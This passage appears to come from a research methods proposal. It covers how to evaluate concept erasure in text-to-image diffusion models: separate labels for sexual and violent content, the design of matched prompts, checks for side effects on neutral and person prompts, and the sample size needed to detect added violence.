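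Labeling sex and violence separately is essential. The classifier in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) considers ten categories, including violence and sexuality, but returns a single yes or no, which hides any overlap. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024), an audit of Stable Diffusion, comes closer by counting a picture as sexual violence only if it scores at least 0.5 for both suggestive content and one of several signs of violence, such as blood, a weapon or a fight. That list leaves out spanking and choking, and the rule ignores a separate label for explicit content, so it could miss some of the most relevant pictures. Human raters could apply both a narrow and a broad definition of violence.

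The four versions of a prompt should share a setting and tone. The sexual prompts should not contain phrases like "without violence", because models sometimes draw things that a prompt mentions only to rule out, as *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) describes.

Two further checks would show whether the edit had done wider damage. The first is to test harmless pairs, such as a bench and a bird, because *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) found that aggressive erasure often makes models worse at combining concepts in neutral prompts. The second is to test subjects that often appear alongside the erased content. In *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that several methods for erasing nudity left models often unable to draw a person at all, a failure that standard measures of picture quality do not test for. They instead asked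 for a picture of a person and checked whether CLIP ranked "person" above 80 unrelated objects. The resulting scores correlated closely with human counts (r = 0.905).

The number of pictures needed would depend on how often the models add unrequested violence. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would require about 435 pictures from each model. The pictures should come from many prompts, because those from the same prompt tend to resemble one another.
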